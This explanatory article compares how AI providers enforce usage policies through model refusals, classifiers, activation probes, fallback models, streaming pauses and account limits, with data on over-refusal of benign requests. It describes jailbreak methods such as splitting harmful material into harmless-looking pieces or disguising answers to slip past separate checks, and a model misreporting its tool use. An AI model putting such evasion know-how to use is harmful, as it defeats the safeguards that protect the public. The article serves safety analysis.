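# How AI providers intervene on requests and users: refusals, automated checks, fallback, delay and account limits compared

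## The points at which a provider can intervene

An AI provider is a company that runs an AI model and offers it through its own app or through products that other firms build on the model. Examples are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Providers forbid some uses of their models, such as writing malware, and can enforce these bans at several points, usually called layers. The model can decline the request. A separate program can stop the request or cut the reply short, and a weaker model can then answer in place of the stronger one. The provider can also delay a reply while it runs a further check, or restrict the user's account, which affects later requests.

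These interventions are hard for users to tell apart. The user doesn't get what they asked for, gets a worse version, or gets it late. But the interventions are based on different information, and they justify different conclusions about the user. Computer security illustrates this well because a defender and an attacker can send identically worded requests.

### One request, start to finish

A user types "Help me test this server for weaknesses" and adds an address. The user may run the server, may be a penetration tester, whom a company pays to attack its own systems and report the weaknesses, or may have no permission to test it.

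In a post on the safeguards of its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited use (such as ransomware), high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. "Dual use" means that the same help is useful to attackers and defenders. Penetration testing is high-risk dual use, scanning publicly accessible systems is low-risk dual use, and setting up a firewall is benign. The request about the server could fall into any of these three groups, depending on what the user wants next. For the high-risk group, Anthropic writes that the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". A user's statement in the chat can't establish either, because an intruder can also type "I own this server".

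The provider has some information before any system reads the message, because the request comes from an account. In a consumer app, the account normally belongs to the person typing. Developers can instead use an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the model and receive the replies. The provider's customer is then the developer, and the provider may not know the person asking about the server. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers, therefore recommends sending a safety identifier with each request, a stable code that marks which end user it came from. This lets OpenAI act against one person without affecting the developer's other users.

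What the provider knows about an account can loosen or tighten the later steps, so two people who send the same request can get different treatment. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, security professionals who verify their identity and describe their work meet fewer interruptions, an arrangement often called trusted access. Only organisations can join the tier that covers authorised penetration testing, so a tester who applies as an individual does not get that access, even with a genuine contract. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which the company published two days before releasing its GPT-6 Astra model, describes a more conservative setting in which the model refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk.

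The next point is the input check, where a classifier, an automated system that is often a smaller AI model, scores the text for one category of risk, here cyber misuse. The provider chooses a threshold, and a text that scores above it is flagged. As with a spam filter, a lower threshold catches more bad messages but also more good ones. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are likely benign. Anthropic calls these requests the safety margin, which it made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The request about the server would probably be blocked, because Anthropic expects to block penetration testing on Fable 5 until it can better limit access to "known good actors", and it blocks a large fraction of even the low-risk requests.

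When a request is flagged at this stage, the provider can block it outright or pass it to a less capable model (a fallback). When Anthropic blocks a request to Fable 5, for example, it notifies the user and sends the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a milder option, response steering. The stronger model still answers, but the system guides it more tightly by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that a model receives along with the user's message.

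If the request gets through, the model's response depends on its training. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) separates pre-training, in which a model learns patterns, from post-training, in which it learns to use those patterns to give helpful answers. Developers also teach a model what to decline during post-training. In the server example, the model might explain how to look for outdated software, ask whether the user has permission, or write that it cannot help. The last of these is a model refusal, which reaches the user as ordinary text, like any other answer.

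Most chat products show a reply piece by piece as the model writes it, which engineers call streaming. Checks can also run during this stage. For example, a reply might open with general advice on securing a server and then move into code for breaking into one. A classifier that monitors the output can stop the reply at that point, but by then the user has read the first half. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, warns that a stop can occur before any output or partway through, and tells them to discard the partial text.

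A user may also hand a whole job to an agent, a model that runs commands itself. For Astra, OpenAI adds a monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised steps. When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue. Over the API, the task stops. Because the monitor checks the model's conduct, a stop does not necessarily mean the user did anything wrong.

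A provider can avoid cutting off a reply the user has half read by holding back the stream until a check has finished. OpenAI describes this as an early, less severe step for users who may be violating its policies. Our server tester would wait longer than usual, then get either an answer or no answer at all.

The last point at which a provider can intervene is after the conversation is over, when it reviews the account's activity. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together to find behaviour that looks like a violation only in aggregate. For example, asking the same question about forty unrelated servers in a week is more suspicious than asking it about one, though the user could be a busy testing firm. The provider's response can range from a warning to a ban.

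A provider can review past requests only if it has kept them. Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep their requests and replies. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, these customers face additional checks on each request, presumably because OpenAI has less material for a later review. Participants in Anthropic's verification programme get looser initial checks, and in return Anthropic by default requires data retention and human review of automated safety flags.

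### Why providers use several layers

Anthropic writes that no single safety mechanism in Fable 5 is a perfect defence, but that together they make the model very difficult to misuse, an approach it calls "defense in depth". OpenAI likewise lists refusals from post-training, classifiers around the model, and offline detection, which is analysis outside the live conversation. These are the companies' descriptions of their own products, and how much protection the layers add to one another depends on how often they miss the same requests.

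Another, more practical reason is that the layers have access to different information. A model reading a long conversation may detect that the user is describing someone else's machine. A classifier can score every message in the same way, and the provider can replace it quickly. After Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier against that technique and returned the model to service on July 1. Account review can detect a pattern that no single message contains.

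A test of one layer therefore measures only that layer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how well the model resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. It notes that these tests ran without the production classifiers and so cover only one layer of the stack. Similarly, what an app lets through can't be used to judge the model alone, because other layers also affect the result.

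### Flag, block, refusal, finding

People often use these four words as if they meant the same thing, and the notices that providers send do not always help.

A flag means that an automated system scored a piece of text (or some other signal) above a threshold. Nothing needs to happen to the user as a result. The system may only log the flag or run a second check. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* states that a notice of an extra check does not by itself mean the company has found a violation of its policies.

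A block is a stop imposed by a system outside the model. Because of the safety margin, a provider may block a request that it believes is probably fine. If a classifier blocks the request about the server, the provider has chosen to lose this answer rather than risk helping with a harmful request, but it has not concluded that this user's request is harmful.

A model can write a refusal itself when no classifier has flagged the request, so a refusal is weak evidence that a classifier fired. Classifiers also sometimes block requests that the model would have answered, so a block is weak evidence of how the model would have responded.

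A finding is a conclusion that someone broke a rule. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes a process in which automated tools pick up signals and trained staff then assess the flagged account or conversation in context to reach a finding. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* ties warnings and account restrictions to content that the company has identified as a violation, and lists severity and past violations among the factors the company weighs. For suspicious cyber activity, however, OpenAI may temporarily limit a user's access while it reviews what happened, so the restriction can come before a finding.

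The terms used in the products obscure these distinctions. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, another page for developers, shows that when a classifier stops a response, the developer's software receives the label "refusal". A refusal that the model wrote arrives as standard text. A developer who counts responses with that label therefore counts the classifier's blocks and misses the refusals that Claude wrote.

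More seriously, a notice can make an automated flag read like a finding that the user broke the rules. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to find interesting patterns in some new configuration options for git hooks, small scripts that run automatically when a programmer records changes to code. The tool returned an error. Its first sentence stated that the request "appears to violate our Usage Policy", but the next referred to "violative cyber content" without the "appears". As far as his account shows, an automated check had only flagged one request.

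### Four questions to ask of any layer

A provider's check might examine the latest message, the whole conversation, the draft reply, the account's history, or identity documents. If someone testing a server described their contract with its owner three messages ago, a check that reads only the newest message will miss it.

A provider's judgment may concern a request, a reply, a conversation or an account, and it can affect more than the system examined. For example, Anthropic tells developers that after a classifier stop they must remove or rephrase the message that triggered it, or clear the history, because otherwise the refusals will continue. An assessment of an account can also affect how the provider handles individual requests. Astra applies a stricter setting to higher-risk accounts, so a refusal there may be due as much to an earlier assessment of the user as to the words they just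 typed.

The third question is how strong the evidence must be. A small chance of harm is enough for a block on Fable 5. OpenAI's rule for completely blocking an individual end user, which currently applies to biology and chemistry, refers to a "high confidence policy violation". It makes sense to require more evidence for heavier consequences, since a wrongly banned user loses the whole service rather than one answer. But phrases like "high confidence" give no figure, so an outsider cannot tell from them how often the provider gets it wrong.

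Finally, interventions differ in who is told about them and what they are told. In a consumer app, the provider can show the user a notice. Over an API, it informs the developer's software. OpenAI returns an error with the code "cyber_policy", while Anthropic returns a policy category and a short explanation, though both fields can be empty. The person who asked about the server learns only what the developer chooses to pass on. They may not be able to tell whether the provider or the developer stopped them, because developers can add their own filters, which OpenAI's *Safety best practices* encourages.

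Providers sometimes intervene without telling the user. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic at first silently lowered the quality of the model's answers to people who wanted help training frontier language models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* recounts the backlash, after which the company switched to openly moving these users to Opus 4.8. Before the switch, a user could have mistaken a deliberately weakened answer for the best the model could produce, and so would have had no reason to complain.

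## Refusal by the trained model

A model refuses a request because post-training has made refusal the likely response to requests like it. The conclusions one can draw from a refusal therefore depend on what the training rewarded.

### How a model learns to decline

Post-training usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate good responses to example requests, including some refusals. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring system gives each one a number (the reward), and training makes the kinds of answer that score highly more likely. Traditional refusal training teaches the model either to answer a request fully or to decline it, and bases the reward on whether it chose correctly.

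A model trained only on examples has to work out the rule behind them. OpenAI therefore trained its o1 and o3 models on the rules as well, using a method called deliberative alignment. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. The developers attach the relevant safety policy to a request and instruct a model to consult it before answering. The model writes out reasoning that refers to the policy, then an answer. A second model, also given the policy, filters out unsafe answers. The developers then remove the policy text and train on the original request, the reasoning and the answer. When a user writes to the trained model, it reasons about the policy from memory.

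The model still had to choose between answering and refusing, which made it sensitive to wording. Yuan and colleagues used two differently worded prompts to ask o3 for the same technical information about igniting fireworks from a distance. o3 worked out a full answer to the prompt that read like an engineering exercise. The other was phrased more like a request for instructions, and o3 considered the policy on weapons in its reasoning, then refused in a single sentence.

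Limiting the model to full compliance or refusal also works badly for dual-use subjects. A question about virology, for example, may have a safe general answer and a dangerous detailed one. Policy writers must then either give up the safe answer or risk the dangerous one.

### Grading the answer instead of the request

OpenAI introduced a different method, safe-completion, with GPT-5 in August 2025. In the reinforcement learning stage, each answer to a safety-related request gets two scores between 0 and 1. The safety score *s* measures how well the answer keeps to the policy, with low values for severe violations. The helpfulness score *h* is high if the answer does what the user asked, or if it helps indirectly, for example by explaining the refusal and offering a safe alternative. The reward is the product:

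*r* = *h* × *s*

Some invented scores for the previous section's request, "Help me test this server for weaknesses", show how this works. A working attack on someone else's server might be very helpful to the user (*h* = 1) but a severe violation (*s* = 0), so it scores 1 × 0 = 0. A bare "I can't help with that" is safe but nearly useless, so it might score 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A reply that explains how authorised tests work and offers a checklist for agreeing the scope with the owner might score 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Because the scores are multiplied, helpfulness can't make up for a safety score of zero, and a bare refusal is rarely the best available answer.

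OpenAI rewrote its policy on wrongdoing so that refusal depends on whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harm, rather than on whether the request seeks advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The model can now answer a question about how car thieves operate with a broad overview of well-known methods. But if a user states an intent to do harm, such as "I want to blow up this building", the model should decline to give even general information that it would give to other people.

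GPT-5's answer to the fireworks question shows the effect. It declined to give the figures, referred the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a list of questions for suppliers. It's debatable whether this is a refusal, because the user didn't get the figures but the reply counts as a success in training. A count of refusals now depends on how partial help is classified.

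### How well safe-completion worked

In a controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers. Those two products differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence about the safety training method.

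The models answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts drawn from ChatGPT traffic, four times each. More than half of the prompts concerned illicit wrongdoing. A reasoning model classified the prompts as benign, dual-use or malicious, judged whether each answer was safe, and rated the safe answers for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

GPT-5 Thinking answered safely more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. In the controlled experiment, safe-completion improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same elsewhere, apart from a small decline on malicious prompts about illicit activity. Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than a point. On the rating scale, a bare refusal scores 1, safety information 2 and suitable alternatives 3, so a model can gain a point or two by adding these to a refusal, without helping anyone do harm.

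Human reviewers then compared answers to 2,000 of the prompts, all on illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. In the controlled experiment, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's, which Yuan and colleagues treat as equivalent. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. They also rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers safe, against 85% of o3's, and found GPT-5 Thinking's answer more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3's in 32%. The method's main benefit was thus more helpful answers at roughly equal safety. The larger safety gain from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking may be partly due to other differences between the two products.

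The mistakes also became milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, an automated grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as having moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. OpenAI designed the method, trained the models and ran the comparison, so the human reviewers are only a partial check.

OpenAI has since extended the approach to agents. The main safety metric for GPT-6 Astra is the "safe completion rate", which covers the model's actions as well as its words. OpenAI has also added simulated working environments to the training so that the model learns to act safely. Outside OpenAI, *ALTSTEER* (2026) does not change which requests a model refuses, but turns the refusal into an explanation with constructive alternatives.

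### Measuring the model alone

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports two kinds of test on the model with the other layers switched off. One uses difficult conversations, chosen because earlier models handled them badly. It is useful for comparing models, but its error rates are much higher than those in ordinary use. The other replays past conversations to estimate how often the model would break the content policies in ordinary use.

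Williams, Sheahan and colleagues explain the replay method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply. An automated grader checks the replies for each kind of violation, and the share that fails is the forecast of how often that violation will occur after release. Once the model is released, the developers can run the same graders on real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

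To forecast how often GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, would violate its policies, OpenAI replayed users' conversations with GPT-5.5. It expected about as many violations overall as with GPT-5.5, including about 8.6 violations of the harassment policy per 100,000 conversation turns. The only statistically significant changes were a rise in disallowed sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns and a fall in disallowed mental health responses from 0.03% to 0.02%. The test was lenient, though. It could falsely show a change in up to one in ten unchanged categories, and OpenAI did not correct for testing several categories at once.

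Williams and colleagues measure a forecast's error by dividing the larger of the forecast and actual rates by the smaller. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error factor of 1.5 for earlier GPT-5 models, so half of those forecasts were off by more. If the harassment forecast were off by a factor of 1.5, the true rate would be about 5.7 or 12.9 per 100,000. The GPT-5.6 card reports a median of 1.2, but on an easier test in which OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself, so neither the model nor the users' messages had changed. OpenAI could not fairly check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the replay system.

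Some errors are far larger. In "calculator hacking", the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They trace most of the large errors to differences between the replay system and the live product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live product, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

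A simple alternative to replay is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. In the GPT-5.4 study, replay was more accurate than this guess in only 11 of 20 categories and was no better on average. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half. Developers most need to know about these large changes, but nobody knows in advance which categories will have them.

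Models rarely recognise replayed conversations as tests. This is a clear advantage over most other tests, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would with a user. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled about 5% of both real and replayed conversations as tests, compared with 99 to 100% of conversations from traditional tests.

The forecasts cover only part of what users do. The studies used ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files. The method simulates one reply at a time, and OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour rarer than one message in 200,000, which may well include serious attempts to plan a cyberattack.

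The rate of 8.6 per 100,000 covers all conversations, most of which have nothing to do with harassment. It could be low because the model handles harassment requests well or because few people make them. OpenAI uses jailbreak tests to learn how the model responds when someone is trying to get harmful help.

### Refusal rates for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks (95% confidence interval 88.4 to 94.4%), while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% (53.9 to 64.1%). The intervals are far apart, so chance does not explain the difference. Some of the difference comes from the choice of prompts, which automated attackers wrote specifically to defeat earlier OpenAI models, so OpenAI expected Sol to do badly. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker not used in training, to check that Astra had not merely learned to resist familiar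 attackers.

The biology results show how much the test set matters:

| Test of the model alone | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber jailbreaks: refused | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| Severe-risk biology jailbreaks: refused | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Severe-risk biology, broader test: safe answers | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Benign biology: not wrongly refused | 98.9% | 97.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol resisted about a tenth of the jailbreaks on the most dangerous biology topics, but it answered safely 94.3% of the time on a broader set that mixed synthetic prompts, real traffic and prompts from human or automated attack exercises. Neither figure is the model's overall refusal rate. The model's name also doesn't identify which version OpenAI tested, because in August 2026 OpenAI released an updated Sol for chat while the July version stayed in use in Codex.

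The last row of the table shows the share of benign requests that the model wrongly refused. This matters because a model can be safe if it refuses everything, as OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* acknowledges. In biology, the share doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely while also refusing fewer harmless ones, which may still be true across all subjects.

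### A stricter boundary for some accounts

These figures describe Astra's standard behaviour. OpenAI also trained Astra to apply a second, stricter refusal boundary to cybersecurity requests from higher-risk accounts. Under this boundary, Astra declines most of the dual-use help that the standard policy allows. OpenAI, not the model, identifies these accounts, using signals such as past activity.

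Biology has a similar setting, under which more dual-use prompts get a restricted answer. Astra scored 0.977 out of 1 for safe completions under this setting, and 0.970 on dual-use biology under the standard policy. The two scores aren't comparable because the stricter setting changes what counts as safe. Astra also applies tighter limits on topics such as sexual content and dangerous challenges if OpenAI knows or predicts that a user is under 18.

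A provider that can adjust when the model refuses can give less help to an account it has doubts about without closing the account. The drawback for users is that the text of a refusal is unlikely to show which setting produced it.

### What a refusal establishes

The model bases its reply on the conversation, the developer's standing instructions and any setting the provider has applied to the account. Its decision concerns the reply it is about to write. It applies no fixed standard of evidence, because its tendency to refuse comes from training rather than from a threshold someone set. The refusal goes only to whoever receives the reply. The model also writes any reason included in the refusal, so that reason is a poor record of why it refused.

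A refusal shows that this model, under these settings, declined this text on this occasion. It does not justify broader conclusions, especially about the user.

A student who asks how a famous computer worm spread may be refused, then get a full answer when she sends exactly the same question again, though her intentions haven't changed. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same text can produce different replies, which is presumably why Yuan and colleagues collected four answers to every prompt. The refusal shouldn't be read as evidence that she meant harm, because the full answer would then be equally good evidence that she didn't. At most, the two replies suggest that her question lies near the boundary between what the model answers and what it refuses.

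If she had reworded the question, the new wording could also explain the change, as it did with o3 and the fireworks. A model update or a new account setting between the two attempts could explain it too. She can't tell from a single retry which of these caused the change.

A refusal rate can also overstate how well a model withstands a user who retries. If Astra had a 91.5% chance of refusing a cyber jailbreak on each attempt, it would refuse ten attempts in a row only about 41% of the time. The true figure could be much higher, because 91.5% is an average over many prompts and the model may refuse most of them every time. OpenAI therefore runs a separate test with attackers that adapt over several messages. When an attacker gets ten attempts, the model fails if it gives unsafe help in any of them.

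Users sometimes give good evidence of intent, for example by stating a plan to hurt someone, and the model then refuses. A reviewer can read the user's statement directly, so the refusal adds little evidence.

A user may be planning harm even if the model has refused none of his requests. Someone preparing to defraud a company might ask on Monday who usually approves payments in a firm of that size, on Wednesday for a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice, and on Friday for help with a simple web page. An honest bookkeeper could ask for all of these, and the model would be right to help with each on the information it has. OpenAI likewise warns in its analysis of cyber threats that a user can combine "individually permissible steps" across sessions, accounts and products into something harmful.

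Safe-completion doesn't solve this problem, because the reward depends on the prompt and the final response, so a harmless answer earns the full reward even if it is one part of a harmful plan. The model has a better chance of recognizing the plan if all the steps come in one conversation. OpenAI tests Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which the danger is clear only from the conversation as a whole, and reports significant gains over earlier models. When the steps are spread across separate chats over a week, the pattern is visible mainly in the account's history, which the provider has to review by other means.

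Refusals can still slow a harmful project. For biological weapons, OpenAI worries less about any single answer getting through, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help. Each refusal would delay the attacker. This argument works best when the necessary steps look dangerous in themselves, as troubleshooting work on a pathogen would. The man with the invoice might never be refused, because his requests may not look dangerous.

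## Automated checks on inputs and outputs

Providers run separate checks partly because users can get around a model's refusals. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe Google DeepMind's work on such checks in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They say the work is needed because current methods of training models to reject harmful requests aren't reliable; if they were, that training might be enough. How much a separate check can catch depends on which part of the conversation it reads.

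### What each kind of check can see

An input check examines what the user sent, so the provider can stop a flagged request before the model starts to reply. But the check has to predict what the reply would contain, and the same input, such as "Help me test this server", could lead to a checklist or a working attack.

An output check scans the reply while the model writes it. The user's phrasing matters less here, because dangerous instructions are dangerous however the user asked for them. But an output check lacks context. "Use twice as much and leave it overnight" could be advice about bread dough or a toxin.

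An exchange check reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it, so it can use the user's question to work out what that sentence is about. However, it has more text to process and can only act once the model has begun to reply. Like the other two checks, it can't establish whether the user owns the server.

Anthropic moved to exchange checks after its testers found two weaknesses in its older system, which scored inputs and outputs separately. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes attacks that break harmful material into harmless-looking pieces, and attacks that get the model to disguise its answer. Both exploit the fact that one check reads only the question and the other only the answer. The attacks also make the model less capable. Under some of them, its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, fell from 74% to as low as 32%. The loss varied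 a lot between attacks, and Anthropic expects that attackers could find new ones that reduce capability less.

### From written rules to a classifier

The older system dates from January 2025, when *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) set out the method that Anthropic still builds on. It begins with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the classifier should allow and what it should stop. For chemical weapons, the disallowed list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production, while the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications. Sharma and colleagues found the allowed list essential for limiting unnecessary refusals, presumably because a classifier that has only learned what is forbidden may treat any talk of chemicals as suspicious.

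The developers then use language models to turn both lists into training examples. A model trained to be helpful, but not to avoid harm, writes requests for every category, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filters out any refusals. The developers make more examples by translating and paraphrasing the existing ones and applying known jailbreak techniques to them, and they have a model invent further attacks. They also add ordinary harmless text, which Anthropic got from contractors instead of from its users' conversations. Finally, they train a language model on the labelled examples to work as a classifier.

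Because most of the examples are synthetic, Anthropic can train a classifier to recognise requests about a new kind of weapon before people start asking about it. To do so, it can edit the list and generate new data.

The 2025 system had one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. After every token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier updated a score estimating whether the complete reply would be harmful, and the system stopped the reply once the score passed a threshold. In automated tests, Claude refused 14% of jailbreak attempts without the classifiers and over 95% with them. The classifiers also increased refusals on ordinary Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation.

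Sharma and colleagues also paid outsiders to attack the system. In more than 3,000 hours of this red-teaming, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a dangerous field. This result comes from an earlier prototype that refused far more than the system behind the 0.38% figure, though the two results are often quoted together. Anthropic reports that participants in a bounty programme did find one universal jailbreak.

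One report from the 3,000 hours of testing also looked like a universal jailbreak at first. The output classifier had correctly flagged the reply, but a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

### A probe on all traffic

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. Testers then found serious vulnerabilities less than half as often. But the exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the original pair, so most of the remaining work focused on reducing computation.

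The solution was a cascade, in which a first check that uses little computation screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a second check that uses more. This reduces total computation and also allows the first check to be oversensitive, since a wrong flag at that stage uses some extra computation but doesn't cause a refusal. An intermediate version used a small language model for the screening and passed on about 10% of traffic. The final system uses a linear probe instead.

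A probe doesn't read the text at all. When a language model processes a token, it produces thousands of internal numbers, called activations, on the way to choosing the next word. Normally the system uses these numbers once and discards them. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

*p* = σ(*W* · *ψ* + *b*)

Here *ψ* stands for the activations at the current token, *W* for the weights and *b* for a constant. The function σ converts the sum, called a logit, into a probability that the exchange is harmful. A logit of zero means a probability of one half, and a higher logit means a higher probability.

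A probe adds very little computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. For Gemma 3 27B, an openly available Google model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, some 20,000 times as many.

Training the probe is harder than running it, because each training example has one label, harmful or harmless, for the whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score after every token. Suppose two conversations open with the same question about fermentation, and only one goes on to discuss producing a toxin. With ordinary training, the probe would learn to rate the shared opening as 50% likely to be harmful, since half of the conversations that begin this way are labeled harmful. It would then give a raised score to anyone who asks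 about fermentation.

Cunningham and colleagues solve this by weighting each token in training by how harmful the probe currently rates it. Tokens that look harmless then have almost no effect on training, even if the conversation later turns harmful. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation has a large effect, as it should, because a single flag can end a reply. They also average the logits over 16 neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't set off the probe. In their tests, the two changes worked better together than either did alone.

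### The combined score

If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to a larger classifier, which Anthropic trained from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

As a hypothetical example, suppose the system blocks anything with a final score above 0, and a toxicologist asks how an antidote to nerve agents works. The probe scores the exchange 2, which is high enough to escalate it to the larger classifier. If the larger classifier scores it −3, the final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25 and the reply continues. If the larger classifier scores it −1, the final score is 1.1 − 0.45 = 0.65 and the system blocks the reply, although the larger classifier alone would have allowed it.

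The probe uses less compute than the classifier but gets slightly more weight because the two make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming and found that two text classifiers' scores correlated more with each other than the probe's scores did with a text classifier's. Combining the probe with a small text classifier also stopped more attacks than using either alone or pairing two text classifiers. Anthropic also says that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's activations than its final output.

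The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did, which is a good reason to let it escalate an exchange but not block one.

### How well the system performed

From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system as a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, scoring live conversations without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of requests (5 in 10,000) for refusal.

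| System | Computation (2025 design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design: separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade with a small language model | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the final system needs about a fortieth of the computation of the single exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0.

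Anthropic reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05% of requests, but the 0.38% comes from the 2025 paper. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073% of requests, and compared with that version, the drop is about a third. The exchange classifier and the intermediate cascade also refused fewer requests than the final system does, so Anthropic accepted slightly more refusals in return for a large saving in compute and possibly better protection.

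Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", while Cunningham and colleagues count all queries. Some of the refused queries may be real attempts to get help with a weapon, so the rate of wrongful refusals may be lower than 0.05%.

To test its protections, Anthropic offered up to $35,000 for jailbreaks that worked on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Participants found one serious vulnerability over an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts.

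That is a good result, but one vulnerability is too few to rank the systems in the table. If the final system were as vulnerable as the intermediate cascade, testers would have found an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and one or none nearly half the time. A bounty programme can also miss what more determined attackers find. Its participants found no universal jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to every question from the intermediate cascade, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools.

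These figures all concern weapons of mass destruction and don't apply to the cyber classifiers on Fable 5. Those classifiers have a large safety margin, so they are much more likely to block someone testing a server.

### OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.6

OpenAI also uses a cascade, but its first check is for topic. For GPT-5.6, a fast classifier determines whether a conversation relates to biology and chemistry or to cybersecurity. If it does, the conversation goes to what OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, a language model trained to apply the company's policy. The reasoner determines which of OpenAI's threat categories, if any, the reply belongs to, and the system blocks replies in the high-risk categories.

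Anthropic's probe is trained to recognise harm, so it should leave most of a biology teacher's questions unflagged. OpenAI's topic classifier would send many of them to the reasoner because they are about biology. The teacher shouldn't notice, since the topic alone isn't grounds for a block. An attacker has to hide the whole subject of the conversation to get past a topic filter, but OpenAI must run the compute-heavy reasoner on a lot of innocent traffic.

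With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added activation classifiers, which read the model's internal activity, as Anthropic's probe does. Some help with the topic filter, and a flag from any one topic classifier is enough to send a conversation to the reasoner. Others watch for signs that the model is about to write something harmful in a high-risk area. If they find any, the system pauses the streaming reply while the reasoner decides whether it can resume.

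All three GPT-5.6 models have the safety reasoner and an updated version of the older topic classifier, but only Sol and Terra have activation classifiers. OpenAI fits the safeguards to what each model can do, which presumably explains why Luna has fewer. Activation classifiers also take extra work because activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train a separate set for each one. A classifier that reads text is easier to move to a new model.

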